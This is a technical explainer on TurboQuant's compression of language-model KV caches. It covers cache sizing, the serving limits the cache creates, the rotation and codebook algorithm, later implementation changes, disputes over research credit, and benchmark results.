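# What TurboQuant's sixfold memory reduction means for AI inference cost and context length

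## What is an AI model's working memory, and why does it limit serving?

TurboQuant is a method for compressing the numbers in a language model's key-value cache, or KV cache, which is the model's working memory for the text it is processing. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm. In a Google Research blog post of the same name, Zandieh and Mirrokni (March 2026) put the memory saving at a factor of at least six. The cache is separate from the model itself. It builds up from each user's text and grows with every word the model reads or writes. Its size largely determines how many people one machine can serve and how long a document each of them can submit.

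### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. MinIO, which sells storage for KV caches, estimates in its guide *KV Cache Sizing* that English has about 0.75 words per token. At that rate, 65,536 tokens is about 50,000 words, or a 200-page book.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention step, in which a token picks up information from the tokens before it. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) writes out the arithmetic, which starts by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices that the model learned in training. This produces three new vectors called the query, the key and the value.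 The query is the current token's search term. The key is a label that later tokens can match against, and the value is the content that a match passes on.

Take the sentence "The ferry turned back because its engine failed". When the model reaches "its", the layer compares the query for "its" with the key of every earlier token. Each comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. That sum is the attention score, and it ought to come out high for "ferry". The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer blends the values in those proportions. In symbols:

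output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V are the stacks of all keys and values so far, and d is the length of one key. Each layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with different matrices. Real heads are seldom as clear-cut as the ferry example.

A model keeps old keys and values because they don't change when new words are added to the end of the text. Each token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Without a cache, the model would have to recompute them all for each word of its answer. Agrawal and Mayer note that with a cache, the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Old queries aren't needed again, and the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka points out that the cache does not hold them.

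### Prefill and decode

Answering a request takes two phases, and the cache plays a different part in each.

The software splits the prompt into tokens, and during prefill the model processes all of them in parallel. In every layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for each token, writes the keys and values into the cache, and runs attention from each token to the ones before it. The result at the last position gives the first token of the answer. These steps are mostly very large matrix multiplications. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) explain in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* that such multiplications keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, so the speed of prefill depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

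Decode produces the rest of the answer, one token at a time:

1. The model takes the token it has just produced and computes a query, key and value for it in the first layer.
2. It appends the new key and value to the cache.
3. It compares the query with every key in the cache and blends the values by their scores.
4. It repeats this in each further layer, and the last layer's output gives the next token.

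The model repeats this cycle for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the whole model, and each pass reads the entire cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever".

### How large the cache gets

A short formula gives the size exactly:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

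The 2 counts the key and the value, since the model stores both. KV heads are the heads with their own keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each of those vectors. Each number is usually stored in BF16 format, which takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Leaving out one of the two 2s is a common mistake, according to MinIO, and it halves the answer.

Two models from Meta serve as examples throughout. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 layers and 8 KV heads. With a head dimension of 128, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and the same 8 KV heads, according to SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, and a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face confirms the head dimension of 128. Each token therefore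 takes 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. Both models have a context window of 131,072 tokens, the most they can handle in one request.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| KV heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Head dimension | 128 | 128 |
| Cache per token | 128 KiB | 320 KiB |
| Cache at 4,096 tokens | 0.5 GiB | 1.25 GiB |
| Cache at 131,072 tokens | 16 GiB | 40 GiB |
| Weights in BF16 | about 16 GB | about 140 GB |

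A Llama 3 token covers about four characters of English text, so the larger model stores roughly 80,000 bytes of cache for each character it processes.

The 70B model has almost nine times the weights of the 8B model but only two and a half times the cache per token, because the two differ in just one factor of the formula, the number of layers. Both models already reduce the cache by sharing keys and values among query heads, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Llama-3.3-70B has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, its cache would be eight times as large, 320 GiB for a full window. The older Llama-2-13B has no such sharing, and in Singh's comparison it needs 0.82 MB per token, against 0.33 MB for the much bigger 70B model. Some newer designs shrink the cache much further, which leaves less for any compression method to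 save.

### Shared weights, private caches

The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. A server loads one copy of them for all its users, but each request needs its own cache. Ten users with 4,096 tokens each need ten caches, and if each conversation doubles in length, the total cache memory doubles too.

TurboQuant, as applied here, shrinks only the cache and leaves the weights unchanged, so the total memory a model needs falls by less than a factor of six. For a single user with a full context window, Llama-3.1-8B's weights and cache occupy about 31 GiB. If Google's sixfold figure is right, compression would reduce that to just under 18 GiB, a saving of a little over 40 percent. With 4,096 tokens in the cache, the saving would be less than 3 percent. The saving is large only when the cache is large, which happens with long texts, many users, or both.

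Operators want many users on each machine because decoding for one user leaves nearly all of the chip's computing power idle. To produce one token, the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with them. Singh calculates that an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, while decoding for one user requires about one operation per byte. Operators therefore run requests through the model together in a group, called a batch, so that the chip produces a token for each request every time it fetches the weights.

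Concurrency is the number of requests a machine serves at the same time. Throughput is the number of tokens it produces per second across all of them, and it matters most for cost. Users instead notice the time to first token, which is the wait before an answer begins, and the gap between tokens after that. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, reports a load test of Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 20,000 tokens and a concurrency of eight. The median time to first token was 0.76 seconds, and the median gap between tokens after that was 15 milliseconds, or about 66 tokens per second for each user while the answer is running. Throughput for the whole machine was 450 tokens per second.

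Time to first token includes any time a request spends in a queue, so a small difference in capacity can produce a large difference in this measure. Anwar and Keshvadi compared two serving programs near the maximum load the hardware could sustain. Their throughput differed by only 4.6 percent, but their median time to first token differed by a factor of 12.3, because one program had fallen slightly behind the arriving requests and its queue kept growing throughout the test.

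### The capacity limit

The chips that run these models, usually graphics processors (GPUs), have a fixed amount of fast memory. The model's weights occupy part of it, and the caches of all current users must fit in the rest.

Anwar and Keshvadi calculate this for the Nvidia L4, a modest card with 24 GB of memory. Llama-3.1-8B takes up roughly 16 GB, leaving at most 8 GB for caches. That is enough for about 61,000 tokens in total, which could be fifteen requests of 4,096 tokens or one request that fills a little less than half of the context window. The actual capacity is lower because the software also needs some of that memory.

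Larger servers run into the same limit. MinIO gives the example of a server with eight H200 chips, which has about 920 GiB of memory left after loading a 70B model. A request with 65,536 tokens needs 20 GiB, so about 46 fit. If 128 arrive together, they need 2,560 GiB, and most of them cannot stay in fast memory. The operator can make them wait, discard their caches and repeat the prefill later, or move the caches to ordinary memory or disk, which MinIO's own product does. Moving the caches is slow because, by Singh's figures, the standard link between a GPU and the rest of the computer is about fifty times slower than an H100's own memory.

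Requests that have to wait for cache memory take longer to produce their first token. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques sent a burst of 300 requests to Llama-3.3-70B on four H100s with an uncompressed cache. The system ran out of cache memory, requests queued, and the slowest one percent waited about 17 seconds or more for their answers to begin.

Two established techniques, paging and prefix caching, ease the capacity problem without changing the stored numbers. Paging assigns cache memory in small blocks as a text grows. Older software reserved a large stretch for each request in advance, which wasted 60 to 80 percent of that memory, compared with less than 4 percent under paging, according to Singh's review. Prefix caching helps when many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, because the server can store the keys and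 values for that text once. On the L4, Anwar and Keshvadi's upper bound rises from 15 requests to 139 if 90 percent of every prompt is the same, a larger gain than sixfold compression alone would give. When every user brings a different document, there is nothing to share, so a server that already uses paging must store fewer bytes per token to fit more users.

### The bandwidth limit

Fitting the cache into memory is not enough, because decode also has to read it. Bandwidth is the rate at which data can travel from memory to the arithmetic units, 3.35 terabytes per second on an H100. For each round of new tokens, one per user, the chip must read

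weights + (users in the batch × tokens per user × cache bytes per token)

The first term stays the same regardless of the number of users, while the second grows with every user and every token. Batching doesn't reduce the second term because each user needs a separate cache.

Which term dominates depends on the workload. Singh calculates the context length at which the two terms are equal. For the 70B model with one user, that length is 427,000 tokens, more than three times what the model can accept, so speed depends mainly on the weights. It falls to 13,400 tokens each with 32 users and 1,700 each with 256. For the 8B model, it is 122,500 tokens with one user and 3,800 each with 32.

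These figures are calculated from specification sheets, but measurements of the smaller model agree with them. Kübler and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 with a single user and prompts of up to 125,000 tokens. Each new token took 6.44 milliseconds, plus about 44 nanoseconds for each token in the prompt. Fetching the 128 KiB of cache for one prompt token at the chip's full rated bandwidth would take 39 nanoseconds, so almost all of the added time is spent fetching the cache. At 125,000 tokens, the time per new token nearly doubles, to about 12 milliseconds.

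Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* that reading the cache accounts for over 94 percent of each decode step when current models that attend to the full text in every layer run with large batches and a million tokens of context.

Capacity and bandwidth are separate limits, so easing one may not ease the other. Paging, for example, lets more requests fit in memory, but the chip still has to read every byte of every cache. Smaller caches can in principle help with both.

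### Fewer bits per number

The only part of the size formula an operator can change is the number of bytes per number. The model's designers fixed the layers, heads and dimensions, and users determine the number of tokens. Quantization reduces the bytes per number by replacing each number with the nearest entry from a short list of permitted values and storing only a code for that entry's position in the list. A 4-bit code can distinguish 16 values, while a 3-bit code can distinguish only 8. The average number of bits per stored number is the bit-width. Dequantization turns the codes back into ordinary numbers, but these only approximate the originals because rounding permanently discards some detail.

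The common choice is FP8, an 8-bit number format that halves the cache relative to BF16, to 64 KiB per token for the 8B model and 160 KiB for the 70B. Four bits would halve it again, not counting any extra data the method stores alongside the codes. TurboQuant works at around 3 to 4 bits.

FP8 has an advantage over TurboQuant that is separate from bit-width, because chips such as the H100 can calculate with FP8 numbers directly. vLLM, the open-source serving program Kurtić and colleagues used for their tests, therefore computes attention in FP8. TurboQuant's codes must be converted back to BF16 before attention can use them, and the chip repeats that conversion for every token it generates.

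## How does TurboQuant compress the cache?

TurboQuant compresses each key and each value separately, as the model writes it to the cache. In the two Llama models, each of these vectors holds 128 numbers. The algorithm stores the vector's length, rotates the vector at random, and rounds each of the 128 resulting numbers to the nearest entry in a short list. The cache then holds the length and 128 small codes. Zandieh and colleagues add a second stage, QJL, which uses one bit per number to encode the rounding error. AMD's engineers, among others, leave QJL out.

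### The trouble with ordinary rounding

A short list of permitted values works well only if the values are close to the numbers being stored. This is hard to achieve for keys because a few of their 128 positions, or channels, tend to hold far larger numbers than the others. Suppose one number in a key is 50 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. If the four values of a 2-bit code were spaced evenly from −50 to 50, they would be about −50, −17, 17 and 50, and every small number would be rounded to 17 or −17.

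The usual remedy is to cut the vector into blocks and store a scale and an offset for each, so that an outlier affects only its own block. In a block of 32 numbers, two 16-bit constants add one bit per number. Zandieh and Mirrokni put the overhead of traditional methods at one or two bits per number, which is a lot when the codes take only two or three. Another approach, calibration, fits the list to sample data beforehand. This takes preparation, and the fit may be poor when a user's text produces vectors unlike the samples.

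TurboQuant needs neither block constants nor calibration. It transforms the numbers so that one list fits every vector.

### Length, rotation and codebook

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. TurboQuant stores this length as an ordinary floating-point number and divides the vector by it, which leaves a vector of length one that holds only the direction. If the length takes 16 bits, storing it adds an eighth of a bit for each of the vector's 128 numbers.

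Next, TurboQuant multiplies the vector by a random rotation matrix, a 128 × 128 table of numbers that the software generates once and uses for every vector. The rotation changes the individual numbers but preserves the vector's length. It also preserves the dot product of two vectors if both go through the same rotation. In the example, the rotation spreads the 50 across all 128 channels.

The rotation makes the numbers predictable. A randomly rotated vector of length one is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever direction it had before. Each of its numbers, or coordinates, therefore follows a distribution that depends only on d, the number of coordinates:

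f(x) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2)

Here x lies between −1 and 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a form of the Beta distribution. At d = 128 it is nearly a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.088. Roughly two thirds of the coordinates should therefore lie between −0.088 and 0.088, whatever text the key came from. The coordinates are also almost independent, so rounding them one at a time loses little.

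Because the distribution is the same for all data, Zandieh and colleagues could compute the best list of values, called the codebook, in advance. For a bit-width of b, the codebook has 2^b entries, which the Lloyd-Max algorithm places to minimise the average squared rounding error. The algorithm sets each boundary halfway between two neighbouring entries, moves each entry to the average of the numbers within its boundaries, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The entries are close together near zero, where most coordinates lie, and farther apart towards the ends.

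With 2 bits, the four entries are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d. At d = 128, these are about ±0.040 and ±0.133, and the boundary between the two positive entries is at 0.087. Take a key of length 20 with a rotated coordinate of 2.0. Dividing by the length gives 0.10, which is above the boundary, so TurboQuant stores the 2-bit code for 0.133. When the software reads the cache, it looks up 0.133, multiplies it by 20 and gets about 2.7 instead of 2.0.

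That is an error of a third on one number. But some restored coordinates are too large and others too small, so much of the error cancels when attention adds up 128 products to get a score.

To recover the original key, the software would also have to undo the rotation. It can rotate the query instead, because applying the same rotation to a query and a key leaves their dot product unchanged. That takes one rotation per query, even if the cache holds 100,000 keys.

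### How large the error is

Zandieh and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between the original and decoded vectors, divided by the original's squared length. They average this error over random rotations rather than over data, so the figures hold for any vector, including the worst case.

| Bits per number | Codebook entries | Squared error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
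| 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.009 | 0.0039 | 0.011 |

Ann, Lee and Oh (2026) recomputed the errors at 3 and 4 bits in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* and got 0.0345 and 0.0095, slightly more than the rounded figures in the table. These errors are squared distances, so the actual distance between the original and decoded vectors is larger, about a tenth of the original vector's length at 4 bits and about a third at 2 bits.

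The upper bound is (√3π/2) · 4^-b, which Zandieh and colleagues derive from a standard formula for fine rounding. The lower bound, 4^-b, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of compression and applies to every possible method, however slow or complicated. With b bits for each of d coordinates, a code can distinguish only 2^(b·d) vectors, so some error is unavoidable if the original vector can point in any direction.

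The two bounds differ by a factor of √3π/2, or about 2.7. Each extra bit divides the bounds by four, so this difference equals about 0.72 bits per number. The actual gap is smaller at the bit-widths in the table. TurboQuant's error is 1.45 times the lower bound at 1 bit and about 2.4 times at 4 bits, so even a perfect method would need about 3.4 bits per number to match TurboQuant at 4 bits.

Part of that gap comes from rounding the coordinates one at a time. Ann and colleagues, who also correct the lower bound, show that rounding them in pairs would reduce the constant in the upper bound from 2.72 to 2.02, and rounding them in threes would reduce it to 1.77. These bounds apply to vectors that could point in any direction. Real keys may have regularities, and a method fitted to them could in principle do better than the lower bound, but it would need the calibration that TurboQuant avoids.

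The sixteen codes of the 4-bit version do not occur equally often, so a variable-length code could store them in about 3.8 bits on average with no further loss. Zandieh and colleagues decided that this 5 percent saving was not worth the extra complexity.

### Biased scores and the QJL stage

A small squared error doesn't guarantee correct attention scores. Each codebook entry is the average of all the numbers that round to it, and averaging removes some of their spread, so decoded vectors extend less far in the original direction. The effect is largest at 1 bit, where the codebook has only the entries ±√(2/π)/√d and the dot product of a query with a decoded key averages 2/π, or about 64 percent, of its true value.

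This bias shrinks quickly as bits are added. For a Lloyd-Max codebook, the average score is the true score times (1 − squared error), which is 88 percent of the true score at 2 bits, 97 percent at 3 and 99 percent at 4.

QJL removes the bias completely. With a budget of b bits, TurboQuant spends b − 1 on the codebook and the last one on QJL, in these steps:

1. It decodes the vector it has just rounded and subtracts the result from the original. The difference is the residual, r.
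2. It multiplies r by a second random matrix, S, whose entries come from a normal distribution.
3. It keeps only the sign of each of the d results, plus or minus, and stores these signs along with the length of r.

When a query q arrives, the software computes the score from the decoded key k̂ and adds an estimate of what the residual would have contributed. For a key of length one, this is

score = q · k̂ + √(π/2) · (‖r‖ / d) · (Sq · signs)

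Each row of S is a random direction, and the stored sign records whether the residual points along that direction or against it. If the query points the same way as the residual, the row raises the score, and otherwise it lowers it. Averaged over random directions, the sum is proportional to the dot product of q and r, and the factor √(π/2) scales it so that the estimate is correct on average.

A single estimate can still be well off, because 128 signs describe a vector only crudely. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the squared error of the score is at most π/2 times the squared error of the first stage, which has one bit less, divided by d. For a query and key of length one, this gives 1.57/d at 1 bit, 0.56/d at 2 bits, 0.18/d at 3 bits and 0.047/d at 4 bits. If all 4 bits went to the codebook, the random part of the error would be about 0.0095/d, a fifth as much, but there would also be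 a bias of 1 percent.

The trade is therefore good at 1 bit but poor at 4. Zandieh and colleagues saw this when they tested both versions on 100,000 text vectors of 1,536 numbers each. The version with QJL estimated dot products better at low bit-widths, but the plain codebook was better at higher ones.

The software can also remove the bias with less memory. Since the decoded vector falls short by a known amount, the software can multiply it by a correction factor, which requires one number for the whole vector instead of one bit for every coordinate. An earlier method called EDEN does this. In *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, by Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), EDEN with 3 bits estimates dot products more accurately than TurboQuant with QJL does with 4. Ben-Basat and several co-authors developed EDEN, but Ann and colleagues, who had no part in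 developing it, calculate a similar gap, with a squared error of 0.0096/(d − 1) for EDEN at 4 bits.

### Outlier channels and fractional bit-widths

Zandieh and colleagues report results for 2.5 and 3.5 bits. These figures are averages, because each code has a whole number of bits. Before any rotation, the researchers separate the channels with unusually large numbers from the rest and run TurboQuant on the two groups independently, with more bits for the outliers. They must separate the channels first because rotating the whole vector would spread the outliers over all the channels.

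For the 2.5-bit version, they describe 32 outlier channels at 3 bits and 96 ordinary ones at 2 bits, and write the average as

(32 × 3 + 96 × 2) / 128 = 2.5

This is an arithmetic error, because the left side equals 288/128, or 2.25. Half the channels at 3 bits and half at 2 would give 2.5, as would 32 channels at 4 bits and 96 at 2. Storing a separate 16-bit length for each of the two groups would also bring the total to 2.5, by adding a quarter of a bit per number, but the formula does not include these lengths. For 3.5 bits, the paper mentions only a different ratio of outliers to ordinary channels.

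Choosing which channels count as outliers also requires looking at the data, so the fractional versions lose some of the main algorithm's independence from data.

### Why implementers dropped QJL

Paolo D'Alberto, of the chipmaker AMD, explains in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) why noise does more damage in keys than in values. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score. If a score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the average error is zero, but the exponential comes out either 2.72 or 0.37 times as large as it should, an average of 1.54 times. If every key had the same amount of noise, this inflation would cancel when the softmax divides by the total. The amount differs from key to key, so some tokens get more weight than they should. In the worst case, one key should receive nearly all the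 weight but noise puts another above it, and the layer passes on the content of the wrong token.

Values go through no exponential, and independent errors in them partly cancel when the layer adds them up.

D'Alberto tested this on artificial keys and values with several distributions, using equal bit budgets. At 4 bits, applying QJL to both keys and values put the attention weights 2.25 times as far from the correct ones as applying it to values alone, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. QJL on keys made the weights less accurate at every budget from 2 to 6 bits, even though it reconstructed the keys more accurately at 2, 3 and 5 bits.

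In *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*, AMD engineers Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit keys and values, first with the codebook alone and then with three versions of the QJL matrix. The codebook alone scored 73.6 percent, higher than every version that used QJL on keys. Two of those versions scored within 4 percentage points of it. The third, which used a matrix of independent normal numbers as Zandieh and colleagues define it, scored lowest.

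The AMD results are less favorable to QJL on values than D'Alberto's theory is. With values at 2 bits, applying QJL to them lowered the score to between 31 and 41 percent. Chakrabarti and colleagues attribute this to the coarse first stage, which leaves a residual that is mostly noise. Their comparison covers one model, but for keys at 4 bits it agrees with D'Alberto's simulations and with the error formulas above.

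### What else changed in practice

Chakrabarti and colleagues made three other changes. One was to replace the random rotation with a Hadamard transform, which mixes the coordinates using only additions and subtractions. The software first flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates. It then replaces each pair of numbers with their sum and difference, and repeats this with different pairs until every output depends on every input. For 128 numbers this takes seven rounds and 896 operations, while a full rotation matrix takes 16,384 multiplications. The Hadamard transform was also more accurate in AMD's tests.

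The theory behind a single Hadamard transform is weaker, though, because the error figures in the table assume a fully random rotation. If a vector has only one nonzero number, one transform turns it into 128 coordinates that are all 0.088 or −0.088, which is far from a bell curve. The 2-bit codebook then rounds them to ±0.133, and the squared error is 0.26 instead of 0.117. *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms* proves that two transforms in a row bring the distribution of each coordinate close to a bell curve for any input. Real keys are rarely so extreme, and one transform evidently sufficed for AMD.

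D'Alberto raises a different limitation, which applies to any single fixed rotation. If a model's keys all lie close to a few directions, the rotation changes those directions but doesn't spread the keys out, so the codebook may fit them badly.

AMD's engineers compress the values more simply, rounding them to evenly spaced levels without the rotation or the codebook. On the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the full procedure brought almost no benefit for 4-bit values and was worth the extra work only at 2 bits. Evenly spaced levels need a stored scale, so the simpler method brings back some of the constants that TurboQuant was meant to eliminate.

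Finally, in models that use full attention throughout, they leave the first and last layers uncompressed, since errors there tend to do the most harm. They estimate that this gives up about 6 percent of the memory saving. For MiniMax M2.5, a large Chinese model, they exempt two layers at each end. The effect was weaker in models that use full attention in only some layers, such as Qwen3.5, and in those they compress all the full-attention layers.

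Chakrabarti and colleagues ran their speed tests with vLLM's turboquant_4bit_nc setting, which stores keys and values at 4 bits each. Their version keeps only the published algorithm's stored length, rotation and fixed codebook, and applies them only to the keys. The proof that scores are unbiased no longer applies, because it depends on QJL, which this version omits.

### Who invented what

The algorithm in the TurboQuant paper differs from PolarQuant, although Zandieh and Mirrokni's Google blog post presents PolarQuant as TurboQuant's first stage and QJL as its second. Zandieh, Daliri and Insu Han published QJL in 2024, and Han, Zandieh, Mirrokni and two others published PolarQuant in 2025. TurboQuant and PolarQuant both rotate vectors at random. TurboQuant then rounds the ordinary coordinates, while PolarQuant describes pairs of coordinates by a radius and an angle, and repeats this on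 the radii until only one is left. Zandieh and colleagues also test TurboQuant against PolarQuant in their paper.

Two other groups have objected that the paper gives too little credit to earlier work. One developed RaBitQ, a 2024 method for compressing vectors in search databases. It also stores the length and applies a random rotation, but then rounds to an evenly spaced grid and corrects the bias with one stored number per vector. In March 2026 Gao, in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, made three complaints as RaBitQ's first author:

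- The TurboQuant paper describes RaBitQ as a grid method and never mentions that it begins with a random rotation.
- It calls RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal" without showing why, although the RaBitQ authors had proved that they match the best possible rate.
- It compares speeds unfairly. TurboQuant ran on an A100 GPU, and RaBitQ ran on a single processor core in a Python translation by the TurboQuant team.

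On the last point, Gao quotes an email in which Daliri confirms that "multiprocessing was indeed disabled". The paper says that RaBitQ ran on an ordinary processor, but not that it was limited to one core.

According to Gao, Zandieh promised by email to correct the second and third points after the conference but refused to correct the first, saying random rotation is "a standard technique in the field". Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct* summarises Daliri's public reply on the conference's review site. Daliri wrote that random rotation is older than RaBitQ, and that TurboQuant's contribution is the exact distribution of the rotated coordinates and the optimal rounding that follows from it. Daliri also wrote that a closer reading of RaBitQ's appendix had shown its guarantee to be optimal, and that the team would revise the paper to acknowledge this. Daliri considered the speed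 comparison marginal to a paper about compression quality, and said the critics had come forward only once TurboQuant became famous. Gao's timeline contradicts that last claim, since it includes emails to Daliri in May 2025 and a complaint to the conference organisers that November.

Neither method is technically better in every respect. Ann and colleagues find that RaBitQ offers the strongest guarantee against rare large errors, while TurboQuant's codebook has the lower average squared error at 4 bits (0.0095 against 0.0115). Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, report that the two perform about equally on KV caches at 3.5 bits and that RaBitQ does better at 2.5. They also could not reproduce the TurboQuant paper's compression speeds with its released code.

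The other objection concerns what Daliri claims as new. DRIVE (2021) and its successor EDEN (2022) compress vectors that computers exchange when they train a model together. Ben-Basat and colleagues point out that the DRIVE paper already derives the Beta distribution of the rotated coordinates, and that EDEN rounds them with Lloyd-Max codebooks. EDEN's 2-bit codebook entries, ±0.45278 and ±1.51042, are the same as TurboQuant's before TurboQuant divides them by √d. They conclude that TurboQuant without QJL is EDEN with its correction factor fixed at 1. Ann and colleagues largely agree, but note that TurboQuant's codebook fits the exact distribution, while EDEN's fits the bell curve that approximates it. DRIVE and EDEN also predate RaBitQ, and Gao and colleagues write that they learned of the two earlier methods only recently.

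For a cache with 128 numbers per vector, the choice between TurboQuant's codebook stage and EDEN matters little. In Ben-Basat and colleagues' own comparison, the best correction factor lowers the squared error by 2.25 percent at 4 bits and by less at lower bit-widths.

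## What did Google test, and where does the sixfold figure come from?

Zandieh and colleagues used two benchmarks to test whether small errors in the stored vectors change what the model writes. Needle-in-a-Haystack hides one sentence in a long document, and LongBench is a collection of tasks on long texts. They also tested TurboQuant on vector search, a separate use. Their results support compression of about 4.6 times with no measurable loss. The only version they tested that shrinks the cache more than six times stores 2.5 bits per number and scored slightly below the uncompressed model.

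### Finding one sentence in a long document

For the needle test, Zandieh and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Meta's 8B model trained to follow instructions. They hid a sentence at varying positions in documents of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and measured recall, meaning how accurately the model retrieved that sentence. At 104,000 tokens, this model's uncompressed cache takes about 12.7 GiB. Each compression method was limited to a quarter of the full cache size, or about 3.2 GiB at that length.

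TurboQuant's four competitors save memory in two ways. PolarQuant and KIVI keep every token and store it in fewer bits. KIVI, according to *Read What Matters* (2026), rounds keys channel by channel and values token by token, and leaves the most recent tokens at full precision. SnapKV and PyramidKV instead delete the tokens they rate as unimportant and keep the rest unchanged. Paper Notes, a site that summarises conference papers, lists these scores:

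| Method | Approach | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed cache | | 0.997 |
| TurboQuant | fewer bits | 0.997 |
| PolarQuant | fewer bits | 0.995 |
| KIVI | fewer bits | 0.981 |
| PyramidKV | deletes tokens | 0.895 |
| SnapKV | deletes tokens | 0.858 |

Methods that delete tokens can fail this test because they may delete the hidden sentence. The other methods' results are so close that the test does little to show which is better. An unrelated sentence probably gets much higher attention scores than the text around it, so it still stands out after moderate rounding.

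*AnchorKV* (2026) reports a harder version of the test, in which the same model had to find and copy a 64-digit number from a cache compressed fivefold. The best of the deletion methods averaged 0.18, compared with 0.99 for the uncompressed cache. Zandieh and colleagues did not run a similar test on TurboQuant.

They don't give TurboQuant's bit-width for the needle test. A caption puts the compression at more than 4×, which would fit their 3.5-bit version.

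### Scores on LongBench

LongBench covers six kinds of task: questions about one document, questions about several documents, summaries, few-shot learning (where the prompt contains solved examples), synthetic puzzles and code completion. Zandieh and colleagues used LongBench-E, a subset with a more even spread of text lengths, and reported the scores below in their April 2025 preprint. Higher scores are better. The last two columns are for Ministral-7B-Instruct and the others are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

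| Task | Uncompressed | KIVI, 5 bits | PolarQuant, 3.9 bits | TurboQuant, 3.5 bits | KIVI, 3 bits | TurboQuant, 2.5 bits | Ministral, uncompressed | Ministral, TurboQuant, 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 45.29 | 45.04 | 45.18 | 45.01 | 43.38 | 44.16 | 47.53 | 48.38 |
| Several documents | 45.16 | 45.70 | 44.48 | 45.31 | 37.99 | 44.96 | 49.06 | 49.22 |
| Summaries | 26.55 | 26.47 | 26.23 | 26.00 | 27.16 | 24.80 | 26.09 | 24.91 |
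| Few-shot | 68.38 | 68.57 | 68.25 | 68.63 | 68.38 | 68.01 | 66.83 | 66.69 |
| Synthetic | 59.54 | 59.55 | 60.07 | 59.95 | 59.50 | 59.65 | 53.50 | 53.17 |
| Code | 46.28 | 46.41 | 45.24 | 46.17 | 44.68 | 45.76 | 47.90 | 46.83 |
| Average | 50.06 | 50.16 | 49.78 | 50.06 | 48.50 | 49.44 | 49.89 | 49.62 |

The average matches a weighted mean of the six category scores, with few-shot learning counted three times and every other category twice.

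At 3.5 bits, TurboQuant's average score equals the uncompressed model's to two decimal places. That is partly luck, because scores in individual categories moved by up to half a point in both directions and the changes cancelled out. KIVI at 5 bits beat the uncompressed model by 0.10, but this isn't evidence that rounding improves a model. Ann and colleagues ran TurboQuant on the same model and benchmark with five random seeds, and the average had a standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds. Their settings were not quite the same as Google's, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 clearly mean little.

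The 2.5-bit version fell 0.62 points short, or about 1.2 percent. Most of the loss came from summaries, where the score dropped by 1.75 points, and from questions about one document, where it dropped by 1.13. On Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, the average fell by only 0.27. The score on summaries again dropped by more than a point, while the score on questions about one document went up.

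TurboQuant clearly beat KIVI at the smaller sizes. It scored almost a full point higher with 2.5 bits per number than KIVI did with 3, chiefly because KIVI lost 7 points on questions about several documents. At the larger sizes, the two scored nearly the same, but KIVI used 5 bits and TurboQuant used 3.5. The comparison slightly favors KIVI and PolarQuant, because they leave newly generated tokens uncompressed, while TurboQuant compresses them too. The advantage is small when prompts are long and answers are short, because nearly all of the cache then comes from the prompt.

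According to Ann and colleagues, the Google evaluation shortened the model's outputs before scoring them, in some cases to the first line or the first token, which affects how widely these scores apply. When Ann and colleagues skipped that step, the uncompressed model averaged 44.15 instead of 50.06. On questions about one document, it scored 19.53 instead of 45.29, probably mostly because extra text after a correct answer lowers a score that depends on matching words. Its code score rose from 46.28 to 61.60.

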